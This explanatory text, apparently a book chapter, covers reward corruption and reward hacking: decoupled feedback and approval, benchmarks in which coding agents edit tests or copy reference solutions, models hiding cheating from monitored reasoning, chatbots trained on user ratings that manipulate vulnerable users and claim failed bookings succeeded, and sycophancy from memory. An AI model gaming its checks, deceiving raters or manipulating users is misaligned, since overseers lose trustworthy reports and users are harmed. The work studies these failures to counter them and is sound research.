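The right side is half the worst-case regret of the worst policy. If that policy could lose 100 points in its worst world, even the best possible agent could lose at least 50 in its own worst world.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. In the mirror world the true reward is 1 − *R*(*s*), and the corruption function is *C*⁻ₛ(*x*) = *C*ₛ(1 − *x*), which cancels the reversal:

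*C*⁻ₛ(1 − *R*(*s*)) = *C*ₛ(*R*(*s*)) = *R*′(*s*)

The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it collects a true reward of *G* over *t* steps in the first world, it collects *t* − *G* in the mirror world. Let *b* be the most that any policy could collect in the first world and *w* the least. The agent's regret is *b* − *G* in the first world and (*t* − *w*) − (*t* − *G*) = *G* − *w* in the mirror world. The two regrets add up to *b* − *w*, so at least one of them is at least (*b* − *w*)/2. Applying this to the world where *b* − *w* is largest gives the result.

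The theorem assumes that the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and that the class contains every reward function and every corruption function. The result depends mostly on the second assumption, which means the robot cannot rule out that the shower really is wonderful and that the reward for baking cakes is the corrupt one. Everitt and colleagues do not find the result surprising, since under these assumptions the observed reward has no reliable connection to the true one. They take it as a reason to be precise about what kinds of corruption can occur.

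Assuming that at most *q* of the states are corrupt is not enough by itself. The researchers construct cases with *n* risky states in which an agent loses almost as much as it possibly could, an average of 1 − 1/*n* per step, or 0.9 out of 1 with ten such states. This happens to an agent that maximises the observed reward, and also to one that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. The second agent knows that some states may be corrupt but cannot find out which.

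### Letting one state report on another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it. If a robot observes a falsely high reward when it stands in the shower, no other observation contradicts it. Decoupled feedback gives the agent information about states other than the one it is in. For example, while the robot is in the kitchen, its owner could tell it that standing in the shower is useless.

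Everitt and colleagues show the difference with two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1. At most one state is corrupt, meaning that the rewards the agent observes while in that state may be wrong. Suppose the agent can observe both states' rewards from either state, and sees (0, 1) each time, meaning 0 for state 1 and 1 for state 2. An ordinary agent would see only a 0 in state 1 and a 1 in state 2. For each possible pair of true rewards, the table lists which states would have to be corrupt to produce those observations.

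| True rewards | Ordinary agent | Agent with decoupled feedback |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | State 2 | Both |
| (0, 1) | Neither | Neither |
| (1, 0) | Both | Both |
| (1, 1) | State 1 | Both |

Both agents know that at most one state is corrupt. The agent with decoupled feedback can therefore conclude that the true rewards are (0, 1). The ordinary agent can rule out only (1, 0), and more visits will not help it choose among the other three possibilities.

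This worked because the two reports agreed. If state 1 had reported (0, 1) and state 2 had reported (1, 1), the agent would have known that one of them was corrupt, but not which. The general theorem therefore requires that the agent can reach every state, and can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2*q* states. At most *q* of those reports are wrong, so the correct ones form a majority. With one corrupt state, that takes three reports. Under these conditions, an agent can learn all the true rewards in a finite expected time, and its average regret per step can then fall towards zero.

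Everitt and colleagues count several existing methods as decoupled, including learning from an expert's actions, from stories, and from occasional careful human evaluations. But the guarantee covers only errors that depend on where the agent is, such as those caused by a wet sensor. If a supervisor misjudged the shower in the same way wherever the robot was, every report would be wrong and a majority vote would confirm the mistake.

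### Judging an action the agent did not take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, apply the idea to actions. Their agent learns from approval, a supervisor's rating of how good an action would be given all its consequences. Because the rating already covers the future, the agent does not plan ahead and learns to choose the action that would get the most approval now.

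If the supervisor rates the action the agent has just taken, an action that tampers with the rating gets the benefit of its own tampering. Decoupled approval prevents this by separating the two:

1. In the current state *s*, the agent's policy π gives each action a probability.
2. The program draws twice from those probabilities, independently. One draw is the action *a*, which the agent carries out. The other is the query *k*, which the supervisor judges.
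3. The agent receives the approval for *k*, which the effects of *a* may have altered.
4. Training makes *k* more or less likely in future, depending on that approval.

Suppose an assistant can either answer a patient or press a button that adds 10 to the next rating. The supervisor rates answering at 1 and pressing the button at 0. At first the assistant does each half the time. With ordinary approval, answering gets 1 and pressing the button gets 10, so the assistant learns to press the button. With decoupled approval, the assistant presses the button half the time whichever action the supervisor is judging. This adds 5 on average to every rating, so answering gets 6 and pressing the button gets 5, the same difference of 1 as in the supervisor's original ratings.

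To see that this holds in general, write δ(*s*, *k*) for the true approval and *c* for the amount that tampering adds. The average change to the policy is proportional to

E[(δ(*s*, *k*) + *c*) ∇log π(*k*|*s*)] = E[δ(*s*, *k*) ∇log π(*k*|*s*)] + E[*c*] × E[∇log π(*k*|*s*)]

where ∇log π(*k*|*s*) is the direction that makes *k* more likely. The equation can separate *c* from the rest because *c* depends on *a*, and *a* is independent of *k*. The last factor is zero, since the probabilities must always add up to 1 and the policy cannot make every action more likely at once. On average, then, the policy changes exactly as it would have done with honest ratings. Uesato and colleagues also prove that a second version, based on a method called Q-learning, converges to the action the supervisor really prefers.

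The researchers tested both versions in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stored each rating as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push. They counted an episode as tampering if the observed and true feedback differed by more than 10 at any point.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
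| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate probably comes from knocking them by accident. The better of the two decoupled agents tampered no more often.

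Most of the fall in tampering, from 78% to 18% or 26%, came from using approval without planning ahead. Agents trained this way tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but did not go looking for the blocks. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. The averages come from only two training runs per method, although the results varied little between runs except under standard reinforcement learning.

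The detector flagged 98% of episodes for an agent that had not trained against it. But an agent that trained with the detector learned to tamper undetected, and did so in 46% of episodes. Decoupled approval doesn't need to recognise tampering, but it doesn't punish tampering either, so the researchers suggest using it with a detector.

The main drawback is the supervision required. The agents trained for roughly 100 million steps, and their approval came from a program that had learned from the true rewards, which a real supervisor wouldn't have. A person couldn't rate nearly as many actions. She would also have to imagine what would have followed from an action the agent never took, and the guarantee assumes that she gets this right.

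It also assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong an assumption for many real settings. A clinic's assistant that puts a patient in a good mood might raise her rating of anything. But if it persuades her that antibiotics cure colds, it raises her rating of one particular action, and judging that action separately will not remove the error. Tampering stayed low in the simulated blocks even though they did not strictly satisfy the assumption, so the method may still work when the assumption is not fully met.

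*The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises another approach, which uses causal diagrams to work out when an agent gains by tampering. One remedy is for the agent to judge every plan by its current reward function, so that it has no incentive to replace that function with one that gives higher rewards.

### Coding tasks with contradictory tests

The agents in the apple world were small networks that learned during the task. Today's coding agents are language models that finished most of their training beforehand, but they have similar opportunities to see or affect the signal that scores them. Programmers check code with unit tests, which run the code and compare the results with expected answers. An agent can usually read, run and edit these tests.

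*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents exploit access to the tests that score them. The researchers took 349 bug-fixing tasks from the SWE-bench benchmark and 103 hard problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, and made the tests contradict the written instructions. In one version they changed a single expected answer, for example from 2 to 3. In the other they added a test that conflicted with an existing one. They told the agents to follow the written description, to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any agent that passed had therefore broken its instructions, so the researchers could count violations without judging the agent's motives.

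OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer and 54% of those with conflicting tests, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems with one changed answer. A model's cheating rate therefore means little without a description of the task.

Zhong and colleagues then compared three levels of access to the tests on the SWE-bench tasks. With full access, agents could read and edit the tests. Hiding the tests reduced violations to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, possible tasks. Read-only access restored the agents' legitimate performance and prevented them from changing the tests, which helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1 that relied mainly on editing. Some violations remained, because an agent that can read a test can still write code to suit that test alone.

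Decision theory predicts the loss from hiding the tests. Tests often contain details that a written description omits, such as the exact wording of an error message, so they are useful as a decision input. They also determine the agent's score. A developer who hides them turns them into audit data, which removes the agent's opportunity to game the score but also takes away information that would help it do the task.

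Repeated feedback involves a similar trade-off. When agents could submit several times and see which tests had failed, their average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%, but their violation rate on tasks with conflicting tests also rose, from 33% to 38%. These percentages refer to different tasks, so the two increases can't be compared directly. If only one test suite in a hundred contains a contradiction, the extra feedback may well be worth having.

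Stricter instructions also cut GPT-5's violation rate, from 92% to 1% on LiveCodeBench problems with conflicting tests, but only from 66% to 54% on the corresponding SWE-bench tasks. Letting the agent stop and call for a person worked better on the SWE-bench tasks. It reduced the rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3, though it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

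The impossible tasks were meant to provoke violations, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary work. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) tested agents on 154 programming problems, nine of which had tests that rejected some valid answers. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, wrote in the expected answers for four of those nine problems (44.4%), but for only 0.7% of the other 145. For Anthropic's Claude Code the figures were 33.3% and 2.1%. Nine problems is a very small sample, but the large difference suggests that agents exploit tests far more when there is no honest way to pass.

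### Newer models

In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked attempted to cheat on some of its cybersecurity tasks. It found that more capable models did not do so consistently more or less often. AISI thinks the details of a model's training have a large effect on this behaviour.

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined records of successful attempts at SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, and found sharp changes in both directions. They counted a violation only if they had evidence that the agent had knowingly exploited the evaluation and that this was relevant to its grade. Many violations involved finding a copy of the reference solution. The table gives the share of passed tasks on which at least one attempt was a confirmed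 violation.

| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

A model that stops exploiting a task may fail it, and the task then drops out of that model's row. Luo and colleagues checked how much this mattered. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed, Fable 5 had a violation rate of 67%, so most of the fall to 11% did not come from comparing different tasks. However, the models did not all have the same access to the internet or to the project's history, so differences in opportunity may explain some of the changes.

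OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar improvement on the company's own test. Given hacking tasks that were difficult or impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without the usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's when it asked the models to evade monitoring, and AISI found that models often did not mention their cheating in their reasoning at all. Both findings are a reason to rely on records of what an agent did and not only on its reasoning.

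According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, Claude Mythos Preview cheated 37.5% of the time on the company's own impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt discouraged cheating, the rates fell to 20.0% and 37.5%. Newer models can evidently cheat much less, but a model that never cheats on one benchmark may still cheat on another.

Cheating also makes a score less useful to the people who rely on it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the longest software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, measured by how long the task would take a person. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the model's cheating.

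### Reading a score, changing it and training on it

In Everitt and colleagues' model, the agent observes its reward, may corrupt it and learns from it in the same process. With language agents, a developer can often control these three things separately, and the evidence for each is different.

There is fairly good evidence that agents cheat more when they can see how they are scored. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated violations in ImpossibleBench, although it also meant that models could no longer edit the tests. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), o3 exploited the scoring in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, where it could see the entire scoring function. METR suggests that seeing the function may have made it easier to bypass and given the model the idea of doing so, but the second set of tasks was also harder and used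 different supporting software. Access to answers has a similar effect. *ProgramBench* (2026) gave models internet access and told them not to cheat, but automated judges flagged cheating in 20% to 36% of tasks for the three stronger models. The paper concluded that blocking internet access was the safer default.

An agent needs more access to change its score than to see it, and a developer can often block that access with ordinary file permissions. There is also less evidence that models will alter their own reward function. In 2024, Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models then rewrote their reward function in a new setting, though in fewer than 1% of cases, and later training against gaming did not eliminate the behaviour. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose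 AI* (2026) treats this as weak evidence because such a sequence of training tasks may not arise naturally.

Restricting an agent's permissions after training, for example by hiding the tests, removes an opportunity to exploit the score but not the tendency to do so that the agent learned in training. ImpossibleBench did not train its agents, so passing a test brought them no reward. Their tendency to pass by any means probably came from earlier training that rewarded passing tests. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) supports this explanation, finding that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks substantially increases the rate at which models exploit flaws in their instructions or scoring.

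An agent can also learn to exploit a score it has never seen. Training on star ratings can make the clinic's assistant more flattering even if it cannot open the file of ratings. Decoupled approval addresses this part of the problem because it changes which behaviour training reinforces. But the developer has to apply it during training, and a clinic that buys a finished assistant can usually decide only what the assistant may read and change.

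The separation is harder to maintain when an agent improves itself by rewriting its harness, the software that connects the model to its tools and tests. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* points out that later versions inherit these changes, so an altered test can persist and further alterations can build on it. Making the tests read-only may achieve little if the agent also maintains the program that enforces the restriction.

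## What happens when human approval is the reward?

An assistant rewarded with human approval can raise its score by influencing the person who gives the rating. Making a test file read-only prevents a coding agent from raising its score by editing the test, but file permissions don't prevent an assistant from influencing its rater.

### Why developers want ratings

Many developers train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate replies, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and its predictions serve as the reward signal. The judges have traditionally been paid annotators who follow written guidelines, but developers are increasingly interested in ratings from ordinary users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons for this interest.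 A thumbs-up click costs the developer nothing, so training can continue without new annotation. Satisfied customers use a product more. A model that learns from its users can also adapt to what each of them likes.

The Meta paper *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds that annotators may not want the same things as users. The researchers studied the heart-shaped "Love" reaction, which users gave to only about 0.1% of messages in Meta's chatbot. They still had 100,000 reactions to train on, which at that rate would take about 100 million messages to collect. New users who gave more hearts were more likely to keep using the chatbot. An increase of ten percentage points in a user's share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week.

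This is a reason to think that hearts reflect satisfaction, but people can be satisfied with bad advice.

### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested what a model would learn if some users gave good ratings to harmful replies. They used four kinds of conversation:

- **Therapy:** the user describes a problem such as gambling or drinking, and wants to carry on.
- **Booking:** the user asks for a flight or a restaurant table, but the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see.
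- **Advice:** the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking.
- **Politics:** the user asks a question that reveals a political opinion.

Another language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down. They then used a training method called KTO to make replies like the thumbs-up examples more likely and replies like the thumbs-down examples less likely. The updated model held new conversations, and the cycle continued until the ratings stopped rising.

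The model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already had safety training and at first behaved well in almost every conversation. Within a few rounds, it had learned to behave harmfully in all four settings. When one simulated user, a pharmacist with a gambling problem, was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell, the trained model called her plan clever and suggested how to avoid being noticed. In the booking conversations, it claimed that failed bookings had gone through. When users asked for advice, it left out the risks, which made them more likely to go ahead, and it agreed strongly with even extreme political opinions. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

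### How a model can target 2% of users

Not everyone who talks about a gambling problem will reward encouragement to gamble, so the researchers divided the therapy users into "gameable" ones, who gave good ratings to harmful encouragement, and others who preferred sound advice. The model could read a short profile of each user. Gameable users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others' profiles described independent people. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour and to give everyone else appropriate advice.

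This result depended on both the reward signal and the decision inputs. Suppose that encouragement raises a gameable user's rating by *a* points and lowers anyone else's by *b*, and that a share *g* of users are gameable. A model that cannot tell users apart gains from encouraging everyone only if

*g* × *a* > (1 − *g*) × *b*

If *a* and *b* are both 5 and *g* is 2%, encouraging everyone lowers the average rating by 4.8 points, while encouraging only the gameable users raises it by 0.1. At this value of *g*, manipulation therefore increases the reward only if the model can identify those users from its inputs.

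Deleting the word "gullible" from the profiles would not have stopped the model from learning whom to manipulate. In a follow-up with equal numbers of gameable and other users, their profiles differed only in favourite colour, red or blue. The model learned to manipulate the users who liked red, and it learned this faster than when the profiles described gameable users as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that calling a user gullible may have made the model more careful.

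In another version, both groups began with identical information, so the model could distinguish them only by how they replied. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. Hiding the profiles therefore made the targeting less accurate, but the model then also harmed some people who had not rewarded it. Half of the users in this version were gameable, so the result doesn't show whether a model could identify gameable users from conversation alone if they made up only 2% of all users.

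A model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will judge its reply, so it can learn only what wins approval from annotators in general. Users reveal much more about themselves. Decoupled approval would not remove the incentive to tell users what they want to hear, because a user who wants permission to gamble would approve of advice that gives it even if the assistant had only proposed that advice.

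In the booking conversations, the model did not need to distinguish between users, because none of them could see the error.

### Why the safeguards failed

The researchers first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They did improve the model's results on public tests, so a developer who relied on those tests could have thought the problem was solved.

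Those tests were poor at detecting the problem anyway. They measured toxicity and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy), and many of the manipulative models scored about the same as the original. When only 2% of users were gameable, the scores did not differ, because ordinary test questions rarely contain the cues that trigger the behaviour.

The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the therapy and politics conversations, the filter caught much of the harmful behaviour, but the model still learned to be harmful from the borderline examples that remained. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from lying about successful bookings. The model instead learned to discourage people from booking,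 which the filter was less likely to flag as harmful. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

### What simulated users can and cannot show

These experiments show that a model can learn during training to find and exploit users who reward harm. They cannot show how many such people exist or how they would rate a real assistant, because the researchers set both when they wrote the simulation. Williams and colleagues say that parts of it were unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, and users who took a harmful step in the advice conversations had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The researchers' argument needs only a small minority of real people to reward harm in their ratings, which seems plausible.

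Real ratings are also much rarer than those in the simulation, where the model rated every conversation. If users react to one message in a thousand, as in Meta's data, reactions from a 2% minority would cover about one message in 50,000. A service with hundreds of millions of users would still collect many such reactions, but they might have less influence than in the simulation. User feedback was also the only reward in the main experiments, whereas commercial developers usually combine it with other rewards.

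### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that it had trained partly on users' ratings, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update included an extra reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI had found this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Suppose, for example, that the primary signal scores a flattering reply 1 point below a frank one, and the user signal scores it 3 points above. The flattering reply then earns a higher total reward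 if the user signal has more than a quarter of the total weight. OpenAI has not said what weights it used.

The evidence that the clicks caused the problem is incomplete. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. An ablation test that removed only the user signal would have shown how much that signal contributed, but OpenAI's account does not include one.

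Before the release, the model did well on most of OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, and decided to trust the users' response over the testers' impressions.

OpenAI says its trials with users measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with usage and preferences between replies. The clicks were therefore part of both the reward and the data used to audit the model. If training had taught the model to please people at the expense of their interests, more thumbs-up clicks in the trial would have looked like success.

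OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it had seen that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI said that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a release, even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and to let some users try new versions early. For training, it promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should discourage replies that people enjoy now and regret later, but Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether users stay, can be much harder to predict from a model's replies.

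### Learning from real users since then

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight the reward gave to predicted hearts. They tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
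| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The most heavily trained version began to say goodbye for no reason, sometimes in several replies in a row. Both heart-trained versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. Hearts rose 28%, from about 1.0 to 1.3 per thousand messages, while the helpfulness score fell noticeably.

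Another Meta team went further and decided not to use such reactions directly as a reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team found users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but often gave one to the final answer, so a model trained to predict those clicks gave higher scores to long answers than to questions. Thumbs-up clicks also clustered at the end of conversations, where flattery was common. The team used the predicted clicks only as one of the scores for choosing training examples.

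The team still pursued engagement. Its main reward came from paid annotators who judged which replies were more engaging, and it chose versions partly by how much people used them. But optimising too strongly for even this reward could reduce engagement. The reward model trained on user conversations scored one new version higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time, yet engagement among active users fell by 2.9% on one measure. The team now aims to keep that rate below 65%.

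A more serious risk is that people may approve of conversations that could harm them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated classifier on more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, or in which the person left moral judgements or important personal decisions to the AI. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were also above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted on the AI's words or judgements in ways they often regretted. People may therefore give a bad rating once they recognise the harm, but many will have rated the conversation before then, or will never recognise it.

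Users rated whole conversations and never saw alternative replies, so the study cannot show that they preferred the risky replies to safer ones. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On 360 artificial prompts, choosing the replies it scored highest did not substantially change the share that were risky. This result is better than raw user ratings would suggest, but such a reward model would not remove the problem.

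The case for learning from users is stronger in programming. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) explains how the software company Cursor retrains its coding agent on users' responses as often as every five hours. In a trial, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The company argues that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so real users provide information that a simulation lacks.

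The agent still found ways to exploit the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent sent an invalid tool command, so the agent learned to send one deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor corrected both problems. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to discover, because they are trying to get something done and notice when it doesn't work. Their argument is convincing for code that fails within an hour, but much less so for flattery or bad personal advice, which may please someone for months.

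### When raters see only part of the work

The simulated travellers gave good ratings to lies because they could not see the failed booking. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem mathematically. In the model, a rater sees only a record of what the agent did, forms a belief about what happened, and tends to prefer whichever record suggests the better outcome. Standard RLHF treats these judgements as if the rater had seen everything, so the agent learns to maximise how good its work looks to the rater.

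For a policy π, let *J*(π) be the true average value of its work and *J*′(π) the average value that raters believe it has. Let *E*⁺(π) be the average amount by which they overestimate its work, counting zero when they do not, and *E*⁻(π) the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

*J*′(π) = *J*(π) + *E*⁺(π) − *E*⁻(π)

Lang and colleagues define two ways in which a policy can go wrong compared with a reference policy:

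- **Deceptive inflation:** raters overestimate the policy's work more (*E*⁺ is higher), and it looks better to them (*J*′ is higher).
- **Overjustification:** raters underestimate the policy's work less (*E*⁻ is lower), but its true value is lower (*J* is lower).

Overjustification is less obviously bad, because the rater becomes better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work she has done, leaving no time to plan what to do next.

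Their theorem compares a policy π* that is truly best with a policy π′ that looks best to raters. If neither policy is best in both senses, π′ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

The proof starts from the assumption that *J*′ is higher for π′ than for π*, while *J* is lower. The difference *J*′ − *J* is therefore larger for π′, and by the equation above this difference equals *E*⁺ − *E*⁻. So π′ must have a higher *E*⁺, which meets the definition of deceptive inflation, or a lower *E*⁻, which meets the definition of overjustification, or both.

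The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines the record the rater sees. It describes the best policy standard RLHF could find with unlimited comparisons, so a real system trained on less data may behave differently. The rater's beliefs can be mistaken, but they must depend only on the record. A rater who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaved would judge its average value correctly.

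Suppose the clinic's assistant has to send patients' records to a specialist. A successful transfer earns 6 points, a failed one loses 4, and doing nothing earns 0. Transfers succeed 90% of the time. The log normally shows only errors, so it is blank both when a transfer succeeds and when the assistant does nothing. The assistant can instead write a full report, which subtracts 1 point for the rater's time.

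When the log is blank, the rater believes with probability *d* that the transfer succeeded, and so values a blank log at 6*d*. The table compares the true values with the rater's estimates for two values of *d*.

| Assistant's policy | True value | Estimate if *d* = 0.5 | Estimate if *d* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send records, log only errors | 5.0 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Send records, write full report | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
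| Do nothing | 0 | 3.0 | 4.8 |

A suspicious rater (*d* = 0.5) teaches the assistant to write full reports. This is overjustification, because the reports stop the rater from underestimating the work but aren't worth producing. A trusting rater (*d* = 0.8) teaches the assistant to do nothing. This is deceptive inflation, because the rater gives 4.8 points for work that never happened. Doing nothing also meets the formal definition of overjustification, because the rater no longer underestimates any successful transfers.

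The switch happens at *d* = 2/3, but choosing a more trusting or more suspicious rater cannot solve the problem, because no value of *d* makes the best policy, sending the records quietly, look best. Let *v* be the value of success, *f* the loss from failure and *p* the probability of success, with *p* below 1. The rater then values sending the records quietly at *pvd* − (1 − *p*)*f*. This is always less than *vd*, the estimate for doing nothing, because an assistant that tries will sometimes make a visible error.

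Changing what the rater sees can solve this problem. If the specialist's computer added a line to the log confirming each transfer, the rater could distinguish success from inaction and would correctly value the best policy at 5.0. The line should come from the specialist's system because an assistant that wrote its own confirmations could also write false ones. Deployers therefore need to choose what raters see as carefully as what the agent sees, and showing raters a longer record is not always better.

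If a developer cannot improve the record, they could tell the training program what raters can see and what they tend to assume. Lang and colleagues tried this on simple software-installation tasks with simulated raters. Standard RLHF selected the wrong policy in all four cases. The corrected version selected the best policy in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. In the remaining case, two outcomes produced the same record, so the ratings could not show which one the rater preferred. The method also requires a good model of what each rater believes, which a developer is unlikely to have. The researchers also mention combining cheap ratings based on the log with a smaller number of expensive ones from people who have checked everything that happened.

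## How does knowing more about a person change a language model's answers?

Training on user feedback can make a model more flattering, but a deployer can also change how a model treats people without further training, by changing what it reads about them. Many chatbots now get this information automatically, by saving notes from earlier conversations and adding them to later ones. Researchers measure the effect by asking the same model the same question with and without the information, which is an ablation test of a decision input.

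### Two weeks of real conversations

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 students at American colleges replace their usual chatbot with one running GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 messages each, about whatever they would normally ask. The researchers then gave these conversations to other models and measured two kinds of sycophancy.

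The test of agreement used ten posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all ten posters were. In one post, a traveller with the right visa slept in a free hotel room during a 17-hour delay while a friend without the visa stayed in the airport. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the poster had done something wrong. GPT-4o scored the answers, and its scores matched the majority of human annotators 81.5% of the time.

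Each model answered with no context, with a student's conversations, with conversations of the same length that were unrelated to the student, and with a memory profile that described the student's personality in at most 20 sentences. The table gives the share of sycophantic answers without context and the change in percentage points with each kind of context. Changes in brackets were not statistically significant.

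| Model | No context | Unrelated conversations | Student's conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | (−0.6) | (+2.1) | +32.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5.3 | +4.5 | +16.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | −8.8 | (+4.9) | (+2.8) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9.2 | +11.7 | +45.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15.2 | +24.7 | (−6.3) |

The memory profile therefore raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate from 30% to about 75%, an increase of about 45 percentage points, or 150% in relative terms. The 45-point estimate is for students who were neither men nor liberals. Estimates for the other groups range from 37 to 48 points, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

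The increase may have come from the prompt's instruction to base the answer on the user's personality, rather than from the facts in the profile. Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions matter more than the information. Supplying the profile without the instruction would test this. For GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the unrelated conversations had nearly the same effect as two weeks of the student's own messages, so some of the effect of a long history may come from its length alone.

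The researchers also shortened the posts and turned quarrels with partners into quarrels with friends, so the forum's verdict may not fit every edited post. This makes the rates in the "no context" column less reliable, but it should have less effect on how much the rates change when context is added, because each model answered the same ten questions every time.

The other kind of sycophancy was reflecting the user's point of view. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained a possible US government policy on a topic such as immigration or taxes, with and without access to a student's conversations. The students rated how close each explanation was to their own politics on a four-point scale. Access to the conversations made no significant difference by itself. But when a model could describe a student's politics very accurately, its explanations were a quarter to half a point closer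 to the student's views than when it could not infer them.

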